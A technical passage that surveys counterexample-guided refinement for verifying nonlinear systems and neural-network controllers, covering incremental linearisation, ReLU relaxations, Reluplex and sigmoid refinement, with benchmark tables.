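Some lemmas fit none of these cases. A monotonicity lemma compares two products, and in the unrolled formula it can compare a product at the start with another two steps later. But the transition formula has variables only for the current and next states. The original implementation assigned the earliest step in the lemma to the current state and every later step to the next state.

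The result is still true, since monotonicity holds for any numbers, but it may no longer exclude the false trace. Suppose a product's factors are 2 and 3 in the first state, 1 and 1 in the second, and 3 and 4 in the third. The original lemma implies that the third product is at least as large as the first. The translated lemma compares only neighbouring states. It does not apply to the first step, where the factors shrink, and for the second step it implies only that the third product is at least as large as the second. It therefore doesn't relate the first product to the third, so a trace with 20 for the first and 12 for the third can return.

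The original implementation gave up when this happened, which Cimatti and colleagues call a refinement failure, but they never observed one in their experiments. In the journal article, they removed the problem by generating only lemmas that stay within one step. They argue that this loses nothing, because a finite number of such lemmas can replace any longer one. In the example, tangent lemmas that fix 2 · 3 at 6 and 3 · 4 at 12 would exclude the false values without comparing the two states.

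### A proof that k-induction cannot find

In the first section's example, x and y start at 2 or more and grow by 1 at each step, while z always equals x · y. The goal is to prove that z ≥ x + y, which that section showed k-induction cannot do at any depth.

In the abstract system, z equals fmul(x, y), so a violation is easy to construct. From x = y = 2, the system moves to x = y = 3, and the solver can set fmul(3, 3) to 1, which is less than 6. In the journal article's account of this example, refuting the false trace produces one lemma:

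if x > 2 and y > 2, then fmul(x, y) > 2x + 2y − 4.

This is the lower bound from the tangent plane at (2, 2). The method adds it to the transition formula for both the current and the next state, and IC3 proves the claim on the next attempt. The initial states also require the equalities from the same tangent lemma, fmul(2, y) = 2y and fmul(x, 2) = 2x, because x or y may start at exactly 2.

The predicates x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2 come from the initial formula, and z ≥ x + y comes from the claim. Together they form an inductive invariant, which we can check by hand. After any step from a state with x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, both variables are at least 3, so the lemma gives z > 2x + 2y − 4. This bound is greater than x + y because x + y is at least 6.

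The first section proved the same claim with an invariant that contained the equation z = x · y. The new invariant consists of three linear inequalities and does not include the product. The system's behaviour is nonlinear, but proving it safe requires only one linear bound on the product.

### Results on polynomial systems

Cimatti and colleagues tested the method on 114 transition systems with products of variables, allowing an hour and 6 GB of memory for each. They built their prototype on IC3 in the model checker nuXmv. Its main competitor, iSAT3, combines interval arithmetic with interpolation. Another competitor also replaces products with a linear abstraction, but it chooses a few simple facts about multiplication at the start and never refines them.

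| Method | Proved safe | Proved unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental linearisation with IC3 | 60 | 15 |
| iSAT3 | 48 | 2 |
| Fixed linear abstraction | 37 | 0 |
| k-induction with Z3 | 22 | 25 |
| k-induction with dReal | 16 | 0 |
| Bounded checking with Z3 | 0 | 26 |

The method proved 60 systems safe, including nine that no other tool proved safe. The fixed abstraction proved 37 safe. Both methods run IC3 on a linear system, so the increase shows the effect of refinement, which adds lemmas on demand. iSAT3 answered "maybe unsafe" for 47 systems, at least six of which are safe.

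Z3 did better on unsafe systems, however, where its exact arithmetic found 11 violations that incremental linearisation missed. Cimatti and colleagues suggest this is because their method also uses linearisation to confirm counterexamples. Someone who suspects a controller is unsafe would do better to start with bounded checking.

Of the 114 benchmarks, 65 come from models of physical systems with continuous dynamics, which a conversion tool turned into transition systems by sampling time at fixed intervals. These are the closest in form to a closed loop with a controller that acts at every time step, and they are mostly nonlinear, with little logical branching. Incremental linearisation had no advantage over iSAT3 on them, proving 33 safe while iSAT3 proved 34. Its overall lead came from the other families, such as two smaller sets with complicated logic and a large linear part, where it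 verified all five safe systems while iSAT3 and k-induction verified none.

For the journal article, the group built the method into nuXmv and tested it again on the same 114 systems. This version proved 65 safe and 16 unsafe, while the figures for iSAT3 stayed at 48 and 2. Four of the five additional safety proofs were for examples the researchers had written by hand, so the improvement is weak evidence of better performance on practical designs. All of the tools failed to solve 17 of the 114 systems.

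### Results with exponentials and sines

The journal article also extends the method to transcendental functions such as the exponential and the sine, which no polynomial equation can define. They too become uninterpreted functions, and the lemmas bound them with straight lines. No complete solver exists for this kind of arithmetic, so the competition is weaker. Cimatti and colleagues used 126 systems, again with an hour for each:

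| Method | Proved safe | Proved unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental linearisation with IC3 | 61 | 26 |
| Fixed linear abstraction | 23 | 0 |
| k-induction with MathSAT | 8 | 21 |
| k-induction with dReal | 3 | 0 |

iSAT3 requires a limited range for every variable, so the group ran a second comparison with all real variables between −300 and 300. Incremental linearisation proved 61 systems safe and 25 unsafe, against 21 and 27 for iSAT3.

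The results differ greatly between families. One family of 50 systems accounts for 43 of the 61 safety proofs. In another family of 57, the method proved only four safe and 24 unsafe, and left 29 undecided. Nobody knows how many of those 29 are safe, because the benchmarks came without known answers. The solvers also ran out of memory much more often than on the polynomial systems, which suggests to the researchers that the solvers may have been accumulating useless lemmas.

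### Two explanations of the success

Cimatti and colleagues offer two possible reasons why such a simple approximation does so well. First, many practical systems are mostly linear, with products in only a small part of the design. Second, even a strongly nonlinear system may have a piecewise-linear invariant, made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", that is strong enough to prove it safe.

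The experiments give some support to both explanations. On the two small sets with a large linear part, only the two methods based on linear abstraction proved anything safe, which fits the first explanation. The Transport Class Model, an aircraft simulation that the researchers give as an example of a mostly linear design, is less informative because the fixed abstraction, iSAT3 and k-induction with Z3 also solved both of its benchmarks. The 33 proofs on the sampled physical models favour the second explanation, because those systems are mostly nonlinear and every invariant the method finds consists of predicates over linear arithmetic and fmul. No experiment measured how the share of nonlinear terms affects the chance of success.

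None of the benchmark families consists of neural controllers, and for these both explanations are only assumptions, which may fail. A ReLU network adds no products, so the closed loop could be almost entirely linear when measured by its number of nonlinear terms. But every neuron adds a choice between two linear cases, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. IC3 depends on queries being quick to solve, and each one would now include the whole network. Sigmoid and tanh neurons each add a nonlinear function, so a loop with these neurons would not even be mostly linear.

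The second assumption is about the shape of the invariant. If the controller keeps the plant well away from unsafe states, as in the one-variable loop, a few inequalities on the plant's state may be enough. If the margin is narrow, the invariant may have to closely follow the boundary of the safe region, which depends on how the network responds at each point. IC3 would then have to find the necessary predicates by refuting false traces, and a trace of k steps includes k evaluations of the network.

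## What is left to linearise in a ReLU network?

A trained ReLU network contains no products of variables because its weights are constants. Each ReLU can be written exactly in linear arithmetic as a choice between two cases. The abstraction step of incremental linearisation therefore has nothing to replace inside the network, and the remaining difficulty is choosing between the two cases for each ReLU.

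A solver can work through these choices directly, or it can start with a rough description of each ReLU and refine it when a false solution appears. The second approach is closer to the original method, but its lemmas are useful only in a particular form.

### One choice per neuron

A neuron with inputs x₁, ..., xₘ computes a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + ... + wₘxₘ + b and outputs y = ReLU(z). The sum is a linear equation, and the ReLU adds a choice between an inactive phase (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) and an active phase (z > 0 and y = z). Bollig defines neural networks as having rational weights. Every finite floating-point number is rational, so writing the weights into the formula requires no rounding. For the controller of the one-variable loop, the formula is u = y₁ + y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x) each add one choice.

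Once we fix the phase of every neuron, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, usually solves them quickly. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limits of solver-based verification to this exponential growth.

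Many combinations are impossible. For example, the two neurons in the one-variable loop cannot both be active, because x would have to be positive and negative at once. But the solver has to derive this from the constraints, and such dependencies are much harder to find in a deep network.

### The triangle relaxation

To refine on demand, we can drop the exact definition of y and keep only some linear constraints on it. The lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z hold for every input, but no linear upper bound holds for all z. A line would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above the graph for large positive z, but a line with that slope falls below zero for large negative z.

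An upper bound therefore requires a known range for z. Suppose z lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses the line that joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (h, h), and obtains three constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ h·(z − l)/(h − l)

Together they define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h). Only neurons whose range of z crosses zero need relaxing, because the phase of the others is already known.

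Interval arithmetic computes the ranges layer by layer, starting from the network's inputs. For each weighted sum, it finds the smallest and largest value the sum could take if its inputs varied independently. This is quick, but it overestimates the ranges in deeper layers, where a neuron's inputs depend on each other.

In the one-variable loop, the condition |x| ≤ 1 puts both x and −x between −1 and 1. The upper edges of the two triangles are then

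y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The right-hand sides sum to 1 for every x, so u ≤ 1. Both outputs are at least 0, so u ≥ 0. We therefore get 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 from the relaxation without considering any phases. The earlier safety proof used no other fact about the network, so the relaxed network and the tangent lemma at (0, 1) are enough to prove the whole loop safe.

### Why another linear inequality does not help

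Suppose the solver returns a false solution in which some neuron's z and y lie inside its triangle but off the graph of the ReLU. For a product, the method would add another linear fact, but for a ReLU, no linear inequality between z and y that holds over the whole range from l to h can exclude the point.

To see why, write the proposed lemma as p·z + q·y ≤ r. All three corners of the triangle lie on the graph, so a true lemma must hold at each of them. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The same weighted average of the three inequalities shows that the lemma holds at that point too.

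The same argument shows that every convex region containing the graph also contains the triangle. The triangle is convex, and it contains the graph because a ReLU never rises above the line segment joining two points of its graph. It is therefore the graph's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the graph.

Tangent lemmas for products avoid this limit because their inequalities apply only in stated regions, such as x > a and y < b. A useful ReLU lemma also needs such a condition. It can split on the neuron's phase or give a tighter bound on a narrower interval.

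### Two repairs for a false solution

The bound 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 is loose near zero. Suppose we need to know that u ≤ 1/2 whenever |x| ≤ 1/4, perhaps to show that the state shrinks quickly there. This is true, since u = |x|. But the triangles for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 also allow x = 0 with y₁ = y₂ = 1/2, which gives u = 1.

This false solution is the midpoint of two real evaluations of the network. At x = −1, the neurons output 0 and 1, and at x = 1 they output 1 and 0. Any linear inequality that holds for both evaluations also holds at their midpoint. Inequalities that link several neurons can sometimes exclude points that the separate triangles allow, but they cannot exclude this one unless they apply only under some condition.

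Splitting on the phase of the neuron y₁ = ReLU(x) removes the false solution:

- If x > 0, then y₁ = x. The other neuron's input, −x, is negative, so y₂ = 0 and u = x ≤ 1/4.
- If x ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0. The other neuron's input is at least 0, so y₂ = −x and u = −x ≤ 1/4.

One split is enough for both neurons, provided the solver works out what the split implies for y₂. If the solver kept the old triangle for y₂, the case x > 0 would still allow x = 1/4 and y₂ = 3/8, giving an output of 5/8, which is too large. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, finds such consequences by passing the ranges through the network again after every choice. This takes time proportional to the size of the network and is much faster than solving a linear program.

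The other repair narrows the intervals and needs no split. Under the condition |x| ≤ 1/4, both neurons' inputs lie between −1/4 and 1/4, so the upper edges become

y₁ ≤ (x + 1/4)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1/4 − x)/2.

They add up to 1/4, which is the exact maximum of u in this region.

For larger networks, Ehlers's tool Planet narrows the intervals by linear programming. It minimises and maximises each neuron's value subject to all the triangles and the property in question, then builds tighter triangles from the results and repeats. Each round needs two linear programs per neuron. This was too slow for the original version of LeNet, a network that recognises handwritten digits and is far larger than many controllers. A single linear program for LeNet took more than 30 minutes.

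Narrowing cannot fully replace splitting. To prove the sharper claim u ≤ |x|, we must exclude every positive output at x = 0. The triangles for any range from −a to a still allow u = a there, so the proof has to treat positive and negative x separately.

Narrowed intervals also depend on the query. The new bounds hold only while |x| ≤ 1/4, so a lemma for the transition system must include this condition. IC3 queries many different regions of the state space, so the solver must either recompute the intervals for each region or collect conditional lemmas, each of which adds another case distinction.

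### Refinement that always ends

Refining a product can go on forever because no finite set of planes matches a curved surface. A ReLU has only two tangent lines, y = 0 and y = z, and each is exact on its own side of zero. Once the solver has the lemma "if z ≤ 0 then y = 0, and if z > 0 then y = z" for a neuron, it cannot assign that neuron a wrong output. Every false solution contains at least one wrong output, so a network with n undecided neurons needs at most n rounds of refinement.

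The slow step is solving the refined formulas, since the last one may contain n choices and therefore up to 2ⁿ cases. Refining on demand saves time if the proof needs the exact behaviour of only a few neurons.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver around this possibility. It extends the simplex method so that a neuron's output may temporarily disagree with its input. Their worked example happens to use the same equations as the controller of the one-variable loop, and asks for an x between 0 and 1 with u between 1/2 and 1. With all values initially 0, the search goes as follows:

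1. The output u is too small, so the solver raises it to 1/2. To keep u = y₁ + y₂, it also raises y₁ to 1/2.
2. Now y₁ = 1/2, but the neuron's input z₁ is still 0. The solver raises z₁ to 1/2.
3. The equation z₁ = x no longer holds, so the solver sets x to 1/2. This makes the other neuron's input −1/2, which agrees with its output of 0.

All constraints now hold, and the solver has found a solution without splitting on either neuron. It splits on a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. When Katz and colleagues ran it on networks with 300 neurons, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often determined the phases of the rest. In the worst case, the solver splits on every neuron, which leaves only linear problems, so in principle it always reaches an answer.

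### Choosing which neuron to split

The false solution can also help choose which neuron to split. Most leading network verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) recasts this search as counterexample-guided refinement. If the relaxed network violates the property, the method runs the real network on the input where the relaxed network's computed bound is lowest. If the real network also violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, the method compares each neuron's triangle with the true ReLU at that input and splits on a neuron where the gap is large and strongly affects the bound.

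They illustrate the idea with two neurons that influence the output equally. The first neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18, and the second's from −4 to 4. If the false solution puts their inputs at 8 and 0, the upper edges of the triangles exceed the true outputs by 1 and 2 respectively. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes the larger error, although a rule based on width would split the first.

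Li and colleagues added this rule to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, and compared it with a standard rule on image classifiers:

| Network | Mean cases, standard rule | Mean cases, guided rule | Mean time, standard rule | Mean time, guided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 9.8 s | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 40.7 s | 29.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 25.2 s | 30.9 s |
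| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 8.5 s | 9.6 s |

The guided rule was also faster on 93% of the problems for the Wide network, but a few hard problems raised its average. The false solution accounts for only part of the improvement. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the input region instead of at the false solution raised the mean number of cases from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one.

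It is unclear how much of this carries over to controllers. Li and colleagues left out control benchmarks because a network with few inputs can be handled more simply, by splitting the range of the inputs and recomputing all the intervals in each part. In the one-variable loop, splitting the range of x at 0 has the same effect as splitting on a phase. This strategy is impractical for a network with thousands of pixels as inputs, but it may be enough for a controller that reads a handful of state variables.

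### Testing a counterexample by running the loop

One step of counterexample-guided refinement, checking whether a counterexample is real, transfers particularly well to neural controllers. When the solver finds a violation in the abstraction, it assigns a value to every variable, including the initial state. If the closed loop is deterministic, only one run starts from that state, and we can compute it by evaluating the network, applying its action to the plant, and repeating this for as many steps as the abstract trace has. The counterexample is real if this run violates the safety invariant; otherwise, no violation of that length starts from that state.

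Incremental linearisation is weak at finding values at which every abstracted product is correct. Running the loop also avoids this search, because all the factors are known numbers by the time the plant multiplies them. Each evaluation of the network is a single pass with no choice of phases.

Suppose we want to prove that |x| ≤ 1/4 after the first step of the one-variable loop. This bound holds because x starts within 1/2 of zero and the next state x' satisfies |x'| = x². However, with the triangles for the range from −1 to 1, the abstraction allows u = 1 at x = 1/2, which gives x' = 1/2. Running the actual loop from x = 1/2 gives u = 1/2 and x' = 1/4, so the abstract trace is false.

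The test settles only one initial state. The solver can return the same false action at x = 0.49, then at x = 0.48, and so on, so excluding one initial state at a time would never finish. Refinement needs a lemma that covers a whole region, and here a split at x = 0 is enough. The test also does not cover later steps of the same run. If the plant is subject to wind or sensor noise, the solver's trace includes a particular disturbance at each step, and the replay tests only that sequence.

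Rounding can also affect the result. In the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because the hardware rounded differently. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of answers marked incorrect from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

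Exact fractions would remove the ambiguity, since a ReLU network with rational weights turns rational inputs into rational outputs. On some plants, however, they are practical only for short runs. The one-variable loop squares its state at each step, which doubles the length of the fraction. If the state starts at 1/2, the denominator has about a billion binary digits after 30 steps. An exact run also describes the mathematical model rather than the deployed controller, which will round its calculations.

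### The collision-avoidance networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested how well general solvers handle the exact encoding. They used networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and it scores five possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

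The comparison used two of the networks and eight simple queries, each asking whether a certain output can reach a given value. All eight have solutions, and each solver had four hours per query:

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 s each |
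| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

Incremental linearisation could not have helped MathSAT with the six queries it failed to solve, because they contain no products.

Katz and colleagues attribute the general solvers' poor performance to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is at least ten times slower than floating point. Reluplex uses floating point for speed, but it can't guarantee that rounding won't cause a wrong answer.

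Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, also uses floating point. It was fast when it could answer without splitting into cases, and timed out otherwise. Its encoding represents each neuron's phase with a very large constant and a variable that is either 0 or 1. If the optimiser temporarily allows values between 0 and 1, the constant leaves the neuron's output with almost no upper bound, which probably partly explains the timeouts.

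Results from the same year suggest that much of this handicap was avoidable. Ehlers ran Yices and Gurobi on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Both were too slow to be practical with the plain encoding, but adding the triangle constraints made them usable, and Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet on most queries. The exact encoding already implies these constraints, but stating them explicitly lets a solver reject many combinations of phases without trying each one. A model checker that sends the exact encoding to a general solver could add them too.

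Reluplex also proved properties that hold for every input in a region. One is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold, where lower scores are better. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total and averaged roughly 37,000 splits each, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. That is still a lot for one query about one pass through a network if IC3 needs thousands of queries. The problem is NP-complete, so the worst case is exponential as far as anyone knows.

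Specialised network verifiers now handle these queries. The 2025 competition included 186 of them, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. All seven tools in the competition entered this benchmark, and none was a general SMT solver. α,β-CROWN came first overall on the competition's main benchmarks, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to use the approach in commercial software, with a worked example for the 2026 version of MATLAB.

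The design of SMT solvers was not the main obstacle. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, also combines a propositional search with an arithmetic procedure, but its arithmetic procedure works with abstractions of the network. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a verifier that similarly combines complete procedures for linear and piecewise-linear constraints with a separate component that tracks the network's architecture. A general solver receives the same network as a flat list of equations and choices that doesn't indicate which neurons belong to which layer.

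## Do smooth activations suit linear refinement better?

Sigmoid and tanh neurons look more like the problem that incremental linearisation was designed for, a curve that straight lines can approximate ever more closely but never match. Refining a ReLU only means choosing between two lines that are known from the start. Sigmoid and tanh are also bounded. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a ReLU has no linear upper bound until the solver has a range for its input.

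Boundedness alone is enough to prove safety in the one-variable loop if a single sigmoid neuron, u = σ(x), replaces the two ReLUs and the plant is still x' = x · u. The earlier proof used only the fact that u lies between 0 and 1, which now holds for every x. Verifying a realistic controller requires more precise facts, such as how quickly the output rises with the input, and those have to come from the shape of the curve.

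### Lines above and below the exponential

The sigmoid contains an exponential. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2017), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, replace eˣ with an uninterpreted function fexp(x) and start with a few axioms:

- fexp(x) is always positive.
- It is 1 at x = 0, less than 1 for negative x and greater than 1 for positive x.
- It is greater than x + 1 everywhere except at x = 0.

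The exponential function curves upwards everywhere, so a tangent never goes above it, and a secant through two of its points lies above it between those points. If the solver proposes too low a value for the exponential at some x, the method adds a tangent. If the value is too high, it adds two secants that meet at that x. The tangent bound holds for all x, but each secant bound holds only between the secant's endpoints, so a secant lemma must include the condition that x lies between them.

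The linear solver computes with fractions, so it generally cannot represent the coefficients of these lines exactly, because eˣ is irrational for every rational x except 0. Cimatti and colleagues therefore bound eˣ between two polynomials derived from its Taylor series, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ... At x = 1, the first three terms give a lower bound of 5/2, and a correction factor turns this into an upper bound of 3.

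If the solver proposes fexp(1) = 2.1, the value is certainly too low. The tangent to the lower polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 at x = 1 gives the lemma fexp(x) ≥ 2x + 1/2, which has only rational coefficients and holds for every x. If the solver proposes 5, the value is too high. With 3 and 8 as upper estimates of e and e², and 0 and 2 as the neighbouring points, the two secants are:

- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then fexp(x) ≤ 2x + 1.
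- If 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, then fexp(x) ≤ 5x − 2.

A proposed value of 2.7 is also wrong, but it lies between 5/2 and 3, so these bounds cannot rule it out. The method then raises the precision by adding two more terms of the series, which narrows the range to between 2.708 and 2.731 and excludes 2.7.

Confirming a real solution is harder still, since the solver cannot represent the exact value of e. The method instead tries to prove that the formula holds for every value within the computed bounds. If the proof succeeds, a solution must exist, because the true value lies within those bounds. On 887 problems from bounded checking, this let MathSAT confirm 72 solutions instead of 44.

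Replaying a counterexample on a sigmoid controller has the same limitation. Unlike a ReLU network, a sigmoid network generally does not turn fractions into fractions, so a rigorous replay produces a small interval for each next state instead of an exact value. The replay is conclusive only if the whole interval lies on one side of the safety limit.

Refinement can also use polynomial lemmas instead of linear ones. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* compares a solver that does this with MathSAT, which uses linear lemmas, on 2,512 problems with exponentials and sines. The polynomial solver proved many more problems unsatisfiable within the first ten seconds, but after 1,000 seconds MathSAT had proved only 44 fewer. Linear lemmas seem to need more time to become precise enough, but may cope better with large problems.

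### The sigmoid as a function of its own

A solver that supports only products and exponentials can encode y = σ(x) as y · (1 + e^(−x)) = 1. In the abstraction, this becomes y + fmul(y, t) = 1 with t = fexp(−x). Each neuron then adds one exponential and one product, and the solver can assign a wrong value to either. At x = 0, for instance, the axioms fix t at 1, but the solver can still choose y = 0.9 and fmul(0.9, 1) = 0.1. It needs a tangent lemma for the product before it can find the correct value, y = 1/2.

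The bounds are also looser. Suppose we want an upper bound on σ(1), which is about 0.731. The tangent to the exponential at 0 gives only e^(−1) > 0, so even with exact multiplication we get no better than σ(1) < 1. The tangent to the sigmoid at 0, 1/2 + x/4, is an upper bound for positive x and gives 3/4 at x = 1.

Experiments with solvers based on interval arithmetic also favour treating the sigmoid as a single function. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) compared three encodings of the sigmoid in the solver iSAT. The first used an equation with a product and an exponential. The second added a dedicated routine that uses the sigmoid and its inverse to narrow the ranges of a neuron's input and output. The third covered the curve with 34 boxes. The dedicated routine was at least as fast as the equation on every benchmark, and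 both clearly outperformed the boxes.

Experiments by Cimatti and colleagues suggest the same. Of 944 problems distributed with the solver dReal, dReal proved 102 unsatisfiable in their original form, but only 44 after the researchers rewrote functions such as the logarithm and cosine in terms of exponentials and sines. They conclude that built-in support for more functions could substantially improve MathSAT too.

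### Two early attempts

The idea of refining a sigmoid network on demand predates incremental linearisation. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) covered the sigmoid with boxes and used a solver to look for violations. Their network had six inputs and three hidden neurons, and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's position from its joint angles. If a counterexample was spurious, their tool made all the boxes about 9% narrower and tried again. The counterexample triggered the refinement but did not affect where it happened, so Pulina and Tacchella call the method counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided.

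The tool took 11 rounds and about six seconds to prove that the predicted position stays within 0.575 metres of the centre. Starting with finer boxes was much slower. For an easier limit of 0.65 metres, boxes of width 0.5 were enough, and the solver finished the proof in 0.13 seconds. It needed 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide and 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide.

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) used the solver iSAT3 to check whether a closed-loop system could reach certain states within a given number of steps. In the system, a sigmoid network moves a cart to balance a pole. With the direct encoding, iSAT3 checked a simple property for three steps within 15 minutes but ran out of time on the fourth. Ehlers says the network had 26 nodes and cites the work as a sign of how hard even small networks were to verify.

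The plant was also difficult to handle. Its equations contain sines and cosines, and approximating a single 20-millisecond step took more than 400 constraints. Scheibler and colleagues therefore gave the solver special routines that treat the network and the plant as complete functions and hide their intermediate values. Checking the simple property over 500 steps, or ten seconds of simulated time, then took 75 seconds. The solver needed 1,024-bit numbers because rounding errors would otherwise have made the intervals too wide. Scheibler and colleagues still concluded that they could handle only very basic safety properties.

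### A lemma with one bend

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, made refinement for smooth activations depend on the counterexample. Their method is the closest transfer of incremental linearisation to neural networks, and it works with tangents and secants in much the same way:

1. **Bound.** Compute a range for each sigmoid's input, and bound the sigmoid over that range with one line above and one below.
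2. **Solve.** Use the network verifier Marabou to look for a violation, with any ReLUs encoded exactly.
3. **Compare.** If there is a violation, compare each sigmoid's output in it with the true value. If all of them are correct, the counterexample is real.
4. **Refine.** Otherwise, add lemmas for neurons with wrong outputs and return to step 2.

Suppose a neuron's input ranges from l to u, and the false solution sets the input to p and the output to a wrong value q. The new lemma uses a function with two straight segments that meet on the curve at p:

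h(x) = σ(p) + β·(x − p) for x ≤ p, and h(x) = σ(p) + γ·(x − p) for x > p.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for every S-shaped activation, there are always slopes β and γ for which h separates the false point from the entire curve between l and u. If q is too low, the lemma is y ≥ h(x), and if q is too high, it is y ≤ h(x).

For example, let x range from 0 to 4, and let the initial lower bound be the secant between the curve's endpoints, (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.982). The secant is 0.741 at x = 2, so the solver can propose y = 0.8 there, although σ(2) is about 0.881. As with the ReLU triangle, no single linear inequality can exclude this point, because it lies inside the convex hull of the curve.

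The lemma instead uses two secants that meet at (2, 0.881), with slopes of about 0.190 and 0.051. They also raise the lower bound at other points, for example from 0.620 to 0.690 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.731.

Left of the inflection point, the sigmoid curves upwards like the exponential, so if the whole range lies there, a single tangent excludes a value that is too low. Otherwise, the lemma has two segments that meet at a point p, and the solver has to consider x ≤ p and x > p separately. If the range includes the inflection point, one of the segments may need a slope no steeper than the curve anywhere on that side. For values that are too high, the rules are mirrored.

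These lemmas have the form incremental linearisation requires, but they give a weaker guarantee than those for ReLUs. One case distinction describes a ReLU exactly, so refinement of a ReLU network always ends. With a sigmoid, false values can keep appearing at new points, and the theorem ensures only that each false solution is excluded. The value σ(p) at the bend is also usually irrational, so a rigorous implementation has to round it in the safe direction, as Cimatti and colleagues do for the exponential.

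A false solution may contain hundreds of wrong outputs. Correcting one is enough to exclude it, but correcting very few per round leads to many rounds, and correcting all of them makes the next query slow. Wu and colleagues allow up to 30 new lemmas in the first round and double the limit each round. They compared six such schedules on 20 problems, and only this one solved all 20.

### Results on image classifiers

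Wu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not closed-loop systems. In the main experiment, a second network, called a generator, alters each image before it reaches the classifier, for example by shearing a digit or adding fog to a photograph. The generator's last layer has one sigmoid per output value, 784 for the digits and 3,072 for the colour photographs. All other activations are ReLUs. The aim is to prove that the classification stays the same for every alteration up to size δ.

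For each of 100 images, they raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed to decide a problem within 20 minutes or found a violation. One pair of networks for sheared digits gave these averages:

| Treatment of the sigmoids | Largest proven δ | Time at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed lines, no case splitting in the network | 0.104 | – |
| Two fixed lines, with case splitting for ReLUs | 0.139 | 7.8 s |
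| Bounds with two segments from the start | 0.137 | 88.9 s |
| Bounds with three segments from the start | 0.137 | 109.8 s |
| Refinement on demand | 0.157 | 84.1 s |

Refinement increased the proven δ on all ten pairs of networks, by about 5% to 13% over fixed lines with case splitting. It averaged between 0.6 and 4.5 rounds. It also took several times longer, partly because it was timed at larger values of δ, which are harder to prove.

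Adding finer bounds in advance did worse than refinement on all six pairs for digits, and worse than never refining on five of them. The extra segments are correct and make the abstraction tighter, but they slow the solver so much that it proves less within the time limit. This agrees with what Pulina and Tacchella found with boxes and is good evidence that refinement should wait for a false solution.

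A second experiment used classifiers with sigmoids in their hidden layers and started from PRIMA, a tighter relaxation that bounds groups of neurons together. The table shows how many of 99 images each method verified within 30 minutes per image:

| Network | PRIMA alone | With refinement | Mean time, PRIMA alone | Mean time, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x100 | 52 | 65 | 107 s | 120 s |
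| 9x100 | 57 | 96 | 136 s | 324 s |
| 6x200 | 65 | 75 | 198 s | 261 s |
| ConvSmall | 56 | 63 | 101 s | 158 s |

The first three names give the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. These networks are as large as many controllers, so size alone would not rule out a similar method for one-step checks. But each query here covers small changes to one image, whereas a one-step check must cover every state that satisfies the candidate invariant. That region can be much larger, which would make the initial lines looser.

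### Splitting the range of a neuron

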